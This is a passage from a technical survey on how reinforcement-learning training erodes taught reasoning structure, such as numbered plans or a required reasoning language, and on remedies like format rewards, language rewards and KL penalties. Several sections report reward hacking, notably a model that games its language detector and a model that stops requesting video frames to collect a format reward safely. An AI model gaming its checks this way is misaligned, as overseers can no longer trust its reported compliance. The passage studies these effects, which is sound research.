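Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) make the broadest comparison in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They trained models to alternate between reasoning and calls to a search engine, with tags around each part. Their reward was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 1 − λ for a correct answer in the wrong format, λ for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. This is the weighted average described earlier, with the pass score as S.

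They tested base models and instruct models, which were further trained to follow instructions. They used both GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method that estimates advantages with a second learned model instead of a group of rollouts. The table gives average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets, without and with the format reward.

| Model size | Base, PPO | Base, GRPO | Instruct, PPO | Instruct, GRPO |
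|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 30.3% → 38.9% | 31.2% → 38.2% | 32.5% → 33.4% | 33.6% → 31.9% |
| 7 billion | 43.1% → 43.4% | 35.0% → 42.0% | 38.5% → 37.0% | 39.6% → 37.8% |
| 14 billion | 47.9% → 45.9% | 46.2% → 49.1% | 43.3% → 45.6% | 44.6% → 47.1% |

Accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The average gain was 4.0 points for base models and 0.1 for instruct models. A plan-trained model is probably more like the instruct models than the base models, since it has already been trained on its format.

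In tests on the 7-billion-parameter base model, giving the format reward a small weight (λ) had little effect, while a very large weight sped up early training but lowered final accuracy, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the format. They settled on 0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model's size. At 0.5, a correctly formatted wrong answer would earn as much as a correct answer in the wrong format.

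They also tried rewarding successful retrieval in the search sections, by giving extra credit to wrong answers when the retrieved documents contained the right answer. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 4.9 points in three of four comparisons and rose by 0.3 in the other.

Two other tool-using systems did better with a format reward. *DeepDive* (2025) trained a web-search agent whose accuracy stayed near 8% without a strict format reward and was about 2 points higher with one. The test set was a small sample of a difficult benchmark, so the gap amounts to only a few questions, but it lasted throughout training. *Atlas* (2026) trained a model to choose among other models and tools. Removing the format reward cut its average accuracy from 59.4% to 53.3%, because malformed tool calls caused failures later in the task.

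In all three systems, the format served a practical function. A search request without the right tags never reaches the search engine, so better formatting directly improves the agent's chances of answering correctly. A numbered plan has no such link to the answer, so these accuracy gains give little reason to expect a similar benefit from enforcing one. The experiments also compared accuracy, so they do not show whether the reasoning inside the tags improved.

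A format reward can discourage the behaviour it is meant to support. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting more frames as it reasoned. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model soon stopped requesting frames. Guessing immediately earned the format reward safely, while every request risked a formatting error and a reward of zero. The researchers dropped the format reward and relied on the software that carries out the requests to enforce the format. An invalid request ended the attempt, so the model could not earn the accuracy reward.

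The same incentive could shorten plans. If each numbered step has a 2% chance of breaking the parser's rule, a two-step plan passes 96% of the time and an eight-step plan 85%. The format reward therefore favours short plans, even on problems that need long ones. A graded score that deducts a little for each faulty step would weaken this pressure. Tracking the number of steps at a fixed problem difficulty would help detect this shortening.

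### Strict rules and unfamiliar templates

A severe penalty for bad formatting can stop a model from learning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward for correctness alone with one that also gave −1 to any response without its final answer in a LaTeX box. Under the second reward, a correct answer outside the box scored worse than a wrong answer inside it. Trained with this reward, an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the formatting rule from the start, but its accuracy later fell and its reasoning became shorter.

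Zeng and colleagues conclude that rigid format rules penalize useful exploration. This explains the Llama result well, since that model often broke the format while finding correct answers. It explains the Qwen result less well, though Qwen is the closer parallel to a model with a taught structure. The size of the penalty may also have contributed. Jin and colleagues still gave correct answers in the wrong format a reward of 0.6 or 0.8, and most base models improved.

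The template can lower a model's accuracy before reinforcement learning begins. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested two Qwen mathematics models at that stage, using the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template, Qwen's own template and the bare question. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | DeepSeek-R1-Zero template | Qwen template | No template |
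|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a question without a template the most familiar prompt. The Llama and DeepSeek base models, however, answered questions more reliably with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template than without one, so templates are not harmful in general.

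Reinforcement learning largely made up for the mismatch. The smaller Qwen model reached about 40% with each template when trained on a suitable set of questions. With the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template, that set had to be broad, and narrow sets left the model with a lower score. The template also affects how much training appears to help, because reaching 40% is a gain of about 32 points from the mismatched template but only 7 from the bare question.

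If the template for an approved plan is unfamiliar to the model, outcome training can erode the plan, because the model initially succeeds less often when it uses the template. Supervised training on enough examples should narrow that gap before reinforcement learning begins. A developer can check by comparing accuracy with and without the template at the start of reinforcement learning.

A well-chosen template can instead make hard problems learnable. *P^2O* (2026) used an automatic prompt optimizer to write a template for problems that a model was failing. The researchers sampled six responses to each problem with the bare question and six with the template. Among problems with no correct response to the bare question, 202 had at least one with the template. The average reward variance within these groups rose from 0 to 0.1205, which gives GRPO differences to learn from. Part of this rise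 would probably have happened without the template, because the researchers selected problems the model had just failed six times, and six more attempts at the bare question might also have produced some successes.

*TemplateRL* (2025) divides each group of GRPO rollouts among several templates, which are high-level solution strategies. With eight rollouts and four templates, two rollouts would follow each. This keeps structured solutions in the samples, which matters because a form is hard to recover once it becomes rare. It does not by itself make the model prefer the structure when the template is absent.

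### A penalty on particular words

Rules can also target wording. The *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev et al., 2026) describes a coding model that the software company JetBrains released in two versions. One reasons at length before answering, and the other, called Instruct, answers directly. The developers removed separate reasoning traces from the Instruct version's supervised examples, but during an early reinforcement-learning run it began to write long, hesitant reasoning in its answers, with many phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". The model had clearly drifted from its supervised form, in this case by adding reasoning instead of losing it.

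The developers responded by penalizing a list of trigger words that included "wait", "actually" and "hmm". The penalty reduced the reward of correct rollouts in three tiers, with larger reductions for more trigger words. They did not apply it to the version meant to reason at length. Near the end of training, the average mathematics rollout contained 7.3 trigger words in the run without the penalty and 0.6 with it.

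Much of this drop reflects shorter responses. The count per 1,000 characters fell by 72%, from 0.75 to 0.21, while the count per rollout fell by 92%. Together, the per-character and per-rollout counts imply that the average response shrank from roughly 9,700 characters to 2,900. The model could also have kept some of the habit but expressed it in words that were not on the list.

The penalty removed an unwanted reasoning habit, which shows that a simple rule can substantially change the surface of the reasoning over a 500-step run, even with no KL penalty holding the model near its supervised starting point. This is not evidence that a similar rule would preserve an approved habit, because a model can satisfy a ban on words by leaving text out, but it has to write something useful to produce a plan.

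### Forcing the form during decoding

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. Before each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid response and blocks the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the constrained probability is

p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u) for an allowed token, and 0 for any other,

where the sum runs over all allowed tokens u. Suppose that the model would open with "Plan" only 5% of the time and the rule allows no other opening. It then opens with "Plan" every time. The form is certain as long as the response finishes within the token limit, but the model itself has not changed. Without the constraint, the rate returns to 5%.

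Using the constraint during reinforcement learning would not teach the preference either. If the update uses the constrained probabilities, a forced token has a probability of 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so its gradient is zero. If the update uses the original probabilities, "Plan" opens every rollout in the group, so its advantages sum to zero, apart from the effects of length normalization and similar adjustments. Later training on other tokens could still lower the model's own tendency to plan. Every constrained response would still pass the parser, so developers also need to test checkpoints without the constraint.

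Unlike constrained decoding, a format reward doesn't guarantee that any single response follows the format, but it can change what the model writes when the format isn't enforced. It also needs some compliant rollouts to reinforce, while constrained decoding works even if the model never uses the format unprompted.

Neither method controls content, since an empty plan can satisfy both a grammar and a parser. Forcing an unfamiliar form can also lower accuracy, as it did when researchers started a model's reasoning in Yoruba. Constrained decoding is therefore best suited to output that other software must read, such as a tool call, where an invalid character would make the whole response useless.

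## Keeping reasoning in a required language

A developer may require a model to reason in the language of the question so that the user can follow the reasoning. A program can measure compliance word by word, so this requirement is the clearest case in which researchers have seen outcome-based training remove a structure and have tested ways to preserve it.

### How reasoning collapsed into English

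The most detailed measurements come from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, into five languages, then trained three small models with GRPO, one language at a time, rewarding correct answers. OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) was trained mostly on English text, while Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) are multilingual.

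A program removes mathematical notation and then computes the word ratio, which is the share of the remaining words written in the required language's script. This reliably separates Ukrainian from English, but it would count Russian as Ukrainian because both use Cyrillic.

Llama's Ukrainian run shows the clearest switch away from the required language. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while the share of Ukrainian words fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. Both changed sharply between about steps 100 and 250. The table gives the share of words in the required language before and after training, measured on translated GSM8K test problems.

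| Required language | OLMo 2 | Llama 3.2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 75.8% → 0.3% | 95.5% → 94.1% | 92.3% → 92.9% |
| Japanese | 86.2% → 2.3% | 97.0% → 96.4% | 96.5% → 95.8% |
| Korean | 93.7% → 14.3% | 90.5% → 82.4% | 96.7% → 94.3% |
| Thai | 81.7% → 1.4% | 94.2% → 84.1% | 87.2% → 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 75.8% → 0.3% | 82.9% → 0.3% | 98.8% → 99.3% |

Llama and Qwen kept reasoning in Chinese and Japanese, which are well represented in most training data, but OLMo lost both. Qwen kept Ukrainian and lost Thai, while Llama did the reverse. So how common a language is doesn't determine whether a model keeps it. How well the model reasons in that language compared with English probably matters more. Size alone didn't prevent the loss either, since a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model ended with less than 1% Chinese or Korean words, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed above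 90% in both.

Accuracy rose by an average of 33 points in the seven runs that switched to English and by 8 points in the other eight runs. Most of that difference comes from OLMo, which started with very low accuracy. Llama gained almost as much in Thai (16.3 points) as in Ukrainian (17.1), although it still wrote 84% of its words in Thai.

### Why English takes over

The researchers trace the switch to occasional English rollouts, which succeeded more often, so training reinforced them like the unplanned rollouts in the two-class illustration. In a further test that supports this explanation, they gave the larger OLMo model each problem in both English and Chinese, before and after training on Chinese problems. Before training, it solved 46.4% of the problems in both languages and 35.8% only in English. After training, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English. The model seems to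 have learned to use its existing English reasoning on Chinese questions, with little sign that it got better at reasoning in Chinese.

Harder training problems can make a model abandon a required language it had previously kept. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K, Qwen still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean. When the researchers mixed in harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%. With the switch, accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 43.1% to 47.5%, yet the model abandoned Korean there too. On general-knowledge questions, the Korean share fell from 71.6% to 23.4%. Training on hard problems can therefore remove a structure from easier or unrelated ones, where dropping it brings little benefit.

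The hard problems alone did not cause the switch away from Korean. After supervised fine-tuning on the same mixture, the model's reasoning on GSM8K was still 96.8% Korean, although its accuracy on MATH500 was only 30.9%.

### What prevented the switch, and at what cost

The researchers tried several remedies on Llama's Ukrainian run. The results below are for GSM8K.

| Training | Accuracy | Ukrainian words |
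|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| Top-p of 0.8 | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Top-p of 0.6 | 63.5% | 80.6% |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Ukrainian and Korean problems | 72.1% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5% | 79.6% |
| Reward for the share of Ukrainian words | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Bonus for at least half Ukrainian words | 62.1% | 85.0% |
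| Discarding mostly English rollouts | 63.8% | 88.0% |

The sampling settings make English rollouts rarer, so training has fewer of them to reinforce. One of the two language rewards adds half the share of Ukrainian words to the score. The other adds 0.5 if at least half the words are Ukrainian and the response has more than ten words. The length condition stops the model from earning the bonus with a very short reply. The last method resamples any rollout that is at least half English.

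It is less clear why the four-language mixture helped. If Ukrainian problems made up only a quarter of the training data, the model may have had less practice on them and not yet started switching languages.

All the runs that kept reasoning in Ukrainian gained 8 to 12 points over the starting model, whichever method they used, compared with 17 for the run that switched languages. The narrow range suggests that most of the shortfall comes from reasoning in Ukrainian and not from any particular method of keeping the model in that language.

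The loss in accuracy was larger on MATH500. The starting model scored 35.6% and the switched model 47.6%, but the runs with changed sampling settings reached only 35.8% to 37.4%, and the four-language mixture fell to 33.2%. Almost none of the improvement remained for Ukrainian reasoning on hard problems.

### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

The idea of a language reward comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For its successor, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

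R_language = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought.

DeepSeek added this score directly to the final reward. If a correct answer earns 1, a response entirely in the target language also earns 1 for its language, twice the weight language had in the Ukrainian experiment.

To test the reward, DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency gradually declined without the reward but stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. The loss in performance may have been small because DeepSeek's models already reason well in English and Chinese, whereas the Llama model was much weaker in Ukrainian.

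*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) still found mixing in the released DeepSeek-R1, despite the reward. The paper also found more mixing in the smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 than in the models they were built from. Restricting the reasoning to Latin or Chinese script improved answers to questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Mixing can therefore improve answers, which helps explain why an outcome reward encourages it.

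### Whether M-Thinker avoids the trade-off

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Natively*, report a method called M-Thinker that almost overcomes the trade-off between language and accuracy. They fine-tuned two DeepSeek-R1 distilled models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 correct solutions in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. They then ran two rounds of GRPO with a much stricter language reward:

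- A response in the wrong language or format gets −1, even if its answer is correct.
- A wrong answer in the required language gets 0.
- A correct answer in the required language gets 1 plus an alignment score between 0 and 1.

To compute the alignment score, the model being trained first solves the English version of the problem. A judge model then compares the intermediate results in one of the trained model's correct English solutions with those in its reasoning in another language, such as Japanese. More overlap gives a higher score. This process reward lets the model learn from its own stronger English reasoning.

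Ablations on the smaller model separate the effects of the two rewards. Without the alignment score, consistency stayed at 99.2%, but accuracy fell from 35.6% to 31.7%. Without the language reward, accuracy rose to 50.2%, but consistency fell to zero. When a weaker judge provided the alignment score, the model did no better than it did without the score.

The table gives average results for the five trained languages on MMATH, a benchmark of 374 problems. Consistency here is the share of responses written entirely in the required language.

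| Training | 1.5B consistency | 1.5B accuracy | 7B consistency | 7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.0% | 34.8% | 8.3% | 58.6% |
| GRPO, correctness reward only | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 65.9% |
| GRPO, with a small language reward | 0.0% | 46.8% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
| M-Thinker, one round | 99.2% | 35.6% | 99.2% | 57.2% |
| M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.5% | 42.7% | 99.4% | 61.8% |

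Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a 4-billion-parameter model in the ACL 2026 version and again reported nearly 100% consistency with superior benchmark performance. M-Thinker's lead over the other methods in the 2025 results depends on a combined measure that counts a correct answer only if the response is in the required language, so a model that reasons in English scores close to zero however many problems it solves. On accuracy alone, M-Thinker trails the correctness reward by 7.3 points for the smaller model and 4.1 for the larger.

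That comparison also favours M-Thinker, which had two rounds of training while the other GRPO models had one. After one round each, the gaps were 14.4 and 8.8 points. M-Thinker did not remove the trade-off, but it made both models more accurate than they were originally, and they nearly always used the required language.

The small language reward in the table weighted correctness at 0.9 and language at 0.1. It failed completely on the smaller model, even in French, which that model had used in half its responses after fine-tuning. On the larger model, it restored four languages to at least 90% but left Korean at zero. The fine-tuned model had also used Korean least, in 0.6% of responses, so training had few examples to reinforce.

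### Losing a language learned from examples

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, come closest to testing the loss of a structure taught through supervision. They fine-tuned two base models on reasoning in the same five languages, then continued with GRPO under different rewards. They also reproduced M-Thinker and tested their own method, PCS. The table gives their MMATH results, averaged over the five languages. Consistency is the share of reasoning steps in the required language.

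| Training | 4B consistency | 4B accuracy | 8B consistency | 8B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.9% | 20.6% | 88.9% | 25.0% |
| Then correctness reward only | 1.0% | 32.9% | 7.3% | 40.0% |
| Then correctness and a language bonus of 0.1 | 93.3% | 26.8% | 98.2% | 31.8% |
| M-Thinker, reproduced | 86.4% | 35.2% | 93.6% | 38.8% |
| PCS | 97.5% | 33.0% | 97.6% | 38.3% |

Outcome training made the models almost completely stop reasoning in languages they had learned to use from examples. A language bonus with a weight of 0.1 was enough to prevent this, although the same weight had failed on Zhang and colleagues' smaller model. One likely reason is that the larger models already used the required language in most steps when the bonus began.

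PCS stands for progressive code-switching, where code-switching means alternating between languages. It introduces the required language gradually:

1. Translate 30% of the steps in English solutions and fine-tune the model on the mixed text.
2. Begin GRPO with a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that have at least 10% of their steps in the required language.
3. Every 40 updates, check whether 90% of the correct, well-formed responses meet the threshold. If they do, raise it by 10 percentage points, up to a maximum of 95%.

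Raising the threshold keeps the bonus informative, since with a fixed threshold the bonus would saturate like the format rewards described earlier. When Wang and colleagues instead made the bonus proportional to the share of steps in the required language, the model switched languages faster but was less accurate throughout training. They suggest that it switched before it had learned to transfer its English reasoning to that language.

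PCS matched the accuracy of the correctness reward on the 4-billion-parameter model and came within 2 points of it on the 8-billion-parameter model. On a second benchmark, it trailed by about 2 points on both models. These losses are much smaller than those from the plain language bonus, which lowered accuracy by 6 and 8 points on MMATH.

The reproduced M-Thinker was about as accurate, but Wang and colleagues found that it had learned to exploit its language detector. The detector judged the response as a whole, so the model could include enough Thai to pass while doing some of the reasoning in English and Chinese. When the share of steps that had to be in the required language rose from 80% to 95%, M-Thinker's combined score fell from 38.2% to 22.9%, while the PCS score fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

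The original M-Thinker paper would have had trouble detecting this, because it measured consistency with the same rule it used as a reward. The reproduction used different starting models, so it doesn't show that the original M-Thinker behaved the same way. PCS also uses the same detector for training and testing, though it checks each step separately.

### How much a required language costs

Most of these experiments compare a model that must use a particular language with one that may use any. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) instead trained two versions of each model, rewarding one for reasoning in the language of the prompt and the other for reasoning in English. Both versions received the same bonus, and only for correct answers. The team trained nine models in 11 languages for 500 steps each on generated mathematics, logic and puzzle problems.

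Both rewards usually worked. Models rewarded for using the prompt's language did so in 94.9% of responses in the languages they had trained on. English reasoning was 1.3 to 4.1 points more accurate on average, depending on the model, and the gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites one small model in which a language reward restored consistency without reducing accuracy.

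These averages leave out the hardest cases because Dobler and colleagues trained a model to reason in a language only if it already did so in at least 2.5% of its responses, and they compared only pairs in which both rewards took effect. Some individual losses in accuracy were also much larger than the averages. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model rewarded for reasoning in Swahili became less accurate on easy mathematics than before training, while the same model improved when rewarded for reasoning in English. Each result comes from a single training run.

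### From languages to decompositions

The process that erodes a required language should also apply to approved decompositions. English was a well-practised alternative that the models sampled occasionally and succeeded with more often. A model trained to plan can similarly fall back on the unplanned reasoning it learned before fine-tuning. If unplanned reasoning succeeds more often on hard problems, the plan could quickly disappear from both hard and easy problems. Developers should therefore track the two kinds of prompts separately.

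The accuracy losses measured for a required language are unlikely to carry over to a required plan. A model can translate each step of a solution without changing how it breaks down the problem, so the losses mostly reflect weaker skill in that language. A plan changes which steps the model takes and may make it more accurate. Plans are also harder to introduce gradually, because half a plan may be useless, while a solution can have half its steps in Thai. These experiments tested the rising threshold only on language.

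Counting the words that are in the required language can fail to detect a loss of meaning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a model whose terms changed in meaning as well as style. A response could be entirely in Korean and still use familiar words in ways that no Korean reader would understand.

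## Penalizing distance from a reference model

A KL penalty grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy saved just before reinforcement learning. Unlike structure rewards and language rewards, it doesn't require anyone to define the form that training should keep. In principle, it discourages the model from losing any of the copy's behaviors, including writing the approved plan.

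The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ],

where the response y comes from the trained model π, and π_ref is the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the trained model favours responses that the reference finds unlikely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

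### The best trade-off between reward and distance

Training with the penalty maximizes

J(π) = E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β sets the price of each nat. If the model could take on any distribution at all, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the reward, which gives R = β · log(π* / π_ref) + β · log Z. Substituting that into the objective leaves

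J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

The optimal policy reweights the reference model's probabilities toward responses with higher reward. If one response earns a reward of 1 and another earns 0, the odds of producing the first rather than the second increase by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

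### How much of the plan survives

In the two-class illustration, the model plans in 95% of rollouts before training. It succeeds in 60% of rollouts with a plan and 70% of those without one. Suppose first that training can change only how often the model plans. The starting odds of a plan are 19 to 1, and the optimum multiplies them by exp(−0.10/β). At β = 0.1 the odds fall to 7 to 1, so 87% of rollouts still have a plan, while at β = 0.01 only about 0.1% do.

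Now suppose training can also pick out the successful rollouts within each class. At β = 0.1, wrong answers almost disappear, and the correct ones keep the proportions they had in the reference model. Correct rollouts with a plan made up 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% of the original rollouts, and correct rollouts without one made up 0.05 × 0.70 = 3.5%, so plans appear in 57 / 60.5 = 94% of the rollouts that remain.

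| β | Planned share if only the form can change | Planned share if successes can also be selected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 94.6% |
| 0.1 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 0.03 | 40.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 94.2% |

The difference arises because a model that can answer correctly every time with or without the plan gains no reward by dropping it. The penalty then favours keeping the plan, as the reference model does. For the same reason, the penalty should preserve a plan that neither helps nor hurts accuracy, which may or may not survive under the outcome reward alone.

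Real training lies between the two columns. The first is too pessimistic because a model gets better at solving problems within each form. But the model often can't tell which line of reasoning will work, so the second column, which assumes it can simply choose to succeed, is too optimistic. The result depends on the gap in success rates that remains once the model has learned what it can. If training raised success to 95% with the plan and 98% without it, with a similar KL divergence in each case, the planned share would be 93% at β = 0.1 and 49% at β = 0.01.

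The optimum also applies to each prompt separately. On a problem that the model can solve only without a plan, a small β removes the plan, even if the model still plans often on average across problems.

In the first case, the log-odds of writing a plan change at the rate

dz/dt = q(1 − q) · [ −0.10 − β(z − z₀) ],

where z₀ is their starting value. At the start z equals z₀, so the penalty exerts no pull at all, and it strengthens only as the plan disappears. It therefore doesn't delay the first losses. Unlike the structure reward, which drives the planned share toward one extreme or the other, it can hold the share at an intermediate level. A β of 0.064 would hold it at 80%.

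### Why a small penalty can still collapse the output

In practice, a very small β may preserve fewer plans than the 94% shown in the second column. Dymetman (2026) explains why in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. He proves that with a right-or-wrong reward, the optimal distribution approaches the reference model restricted to its correct responses as β shrinks. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution, because it would have to balance probabilities across every correct response. Memorizing a few correct responses is much easier. When β is small, even a slight advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for any distance from the reference, so training favours memorizing those few responses.

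Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which count as correct when the first and last symbols match. His trained model could see only the previous symbol, so the simplest way to produce a match was to repeat one symbol throughout. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that do this, and at β = 0.1, it put 97% on one of them. The ideal distribution gives about 49% to the six other correct sequences. A less restricted model, which could represent the ideal distribution, also collapsed when β was small enough.

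Dymetman describes the argument as a qualitative prediction, and his model is tiny. Still, the argument implies that the figure could fall below 94%. A reasoning model could collapse onto whichever form most easily produces correct answers, which might be a stock plan or no plan.

### A plan is cheap to drop

KL divergence adds up changes over the whole response, regardless of how much each one matters to a reader. Suppose the first token determines whether the model writes a plan, and all later tokens follow the reference model's distribution. If the reference model plans in 95% of responses, a model that plans in 50% has a KL divergence of 0.83 nats from it, and a model that never plans has a divergence of log(1/0.05) = 3.0 nats.

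Barely noticeable changes in wording can increase the divergence more than losing the plan does. Shifting an even choice between two words to 57 to 43 adds about 0.0098 nats, so 500 such shifts in a response add about 4.9 nats, though the response would read much the same. Losing the plan from a 500-token response adds only about 3 nats, or 0.006 nats per token, which a developer who watched the average could easily miss. Logging the divergence separately at the point where a plan should begin would make the change visible.

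More thorough supervised training slowly increases the KL divergence required to remove plans. If the model starts with plans in 99% of rollouts, removing them all requires a divergence of 4.6 nats. At β = 0.1, the share of rollouts with plans in the first case would then settle at 97% instead of 87%, but at β = 0.01 it would still fall below 1%.

A developer could instead give structural tokens a higher weight in the penalty. Weighting the opening decision by 10 at β = 0.01 has the same effect on that decision as β = 0.1, without restraining the rest of the response as strongly. The weight has to apply wherever a plan could begin, whether or not the model writes one. A model could still write the word "Plan" with nothing useful after it, so the developer would need to weight the plan's contents too. The experiments in the rest of this section use ordinary penalties, so they don't test this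 idea.

Another limitation, which no weighting fixes, is that the penalty compares the two models only on text that the trained model writes. It doesn't directly constrain what the model does when a tester changes a step, so the answer could stop depending on the plan with little increase in KL.

### Distance and over-optimization

The mismatch between distance and behaviour appeared in earlier work on learned rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training optimizes too strongly for an imperfect reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking both the proxy score and the gold reward.

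The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R_gold = d · (a − b · log d), with d = √KL,

where a and b depend on the proxy. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

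Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it did not change the gold score at a given distance from the reference model. The penalty made the score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. They caution that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings.

Gao and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with sampling many responses and keeping the one the proxy scored highest. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement. They conclude that KL is a poor way to compare amounts of optimization between methods. Dropping a plan is an example of a small but well-targeted change, which they note could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget.

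The parallel with outcome rewards is loose because a program that checks answers measures correctness much better than a learned proxy does. However, the program doesn't measure the approved structure either.

### Where to put the penalty and how to estimate it

No one can compute KL exactly over every possible response, so training estimates it from rollouts. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimates. With r = π_ref / π for a sampled token, they are

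K1 = −log r and K3 = r − 1 − log r.

K1 and K3 both have the right average. Suppose the share of responses that start with a plan has fallen from 95% to 50%. For a response's first token, K1 is −0.64 if the model starts a plan and 2.30 if it doesn't, while K3 is 0.26 and 1.40. Both average 0.83, but K3 varies less from rollout to rollout, which is why many developers prefer it.

How training uses the estimate matters more. If the developer subtracts it from the reward, rollouts with a high estimate become less likely. If the developer adds it to the loss, as GRPO does, each update follows the estimate's gradient and treats the sampled text as fixed. The two methods give different updates, and an estimate that is correct on average can still push the model in the wrong direction.

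The table compares their findings with the two-class illustration, where only the form can change. The planned shares are calculated from the average update for each method.

| Estimate and place | Average push | Training in the runs by Shah and colleagues | Planned share, β = 0.1 | Planned share, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable | 87% | 0.1% |
| K1 in the loss | None | Unstable | 0% | 0% |
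| K3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed | 65% | 0% |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable | 78% | 9% |

K1 in the loss averages out to no penalty, so a developer could wrongly believe that it protects the plan. K3 in the reward penalizes a token whenever the two models assign it different probabilities, even if the trained model now uses that token less often than the reference model does. In the illustration, once the planned share drops below about 22%, this penalty pushes it down further.

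When the k3 estimate of KL divergence is added to the loss, as is usual with GRPO, it keeps pulling the model strongly toward the reference as plans become rare. At β = 0.01, plans remain in 9% of rollouts, so a group of eight includes at least one about 55% of the time. But the pull comes from the few rollouts with plans that the model happens to sample, so it is erratic when they are scarce.

Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics and college-level physics, chemistry and biology. Settings in which the KL penalty's gradient was correct on average gave better results in both mathematics and the sciences. A KL penalty also helped stabilize training when an older copy of the model generated the rollouts. The experiments measured accuracy and stability, so they provide no direct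 evidence about which estimate best preserves a taught form of reasoning.

### Why a coefficient doesn't transfer

The effect of a given β depends on the reference model's accuracy. Under the ideal optimum, reaching 90% accuracy requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target accuracy and calculating β from that target and an estimate of the reference model's accuracy.

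GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. With a standard deviation near 0.5, rewards count about twice as much, so β is effectively halved. With the correctly estimated penalty, the planned share at β = 0.1 would then settle at about 71% instead of 87%.

A penalty strong enough to protect the plan may also reduce accuracy. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, for example, KL penalties kept the chain of thought from disappearing but hurt performance. In the communication games, one KL penalty restored much of a speaker's fluency but less of its usefulness to human listeners.

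### Refreshing the reference

A fixed reference becomes more restrictive the further the model moves from it. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the accumulated KL can dominate training after a few hundred steps and leave the model with little useful signal. The survey describes ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), a 2025 method that addresses this by periodically replacing the reference with a recent copy of the trained model and resetting the optimizer, which clears its running averages from past updates.

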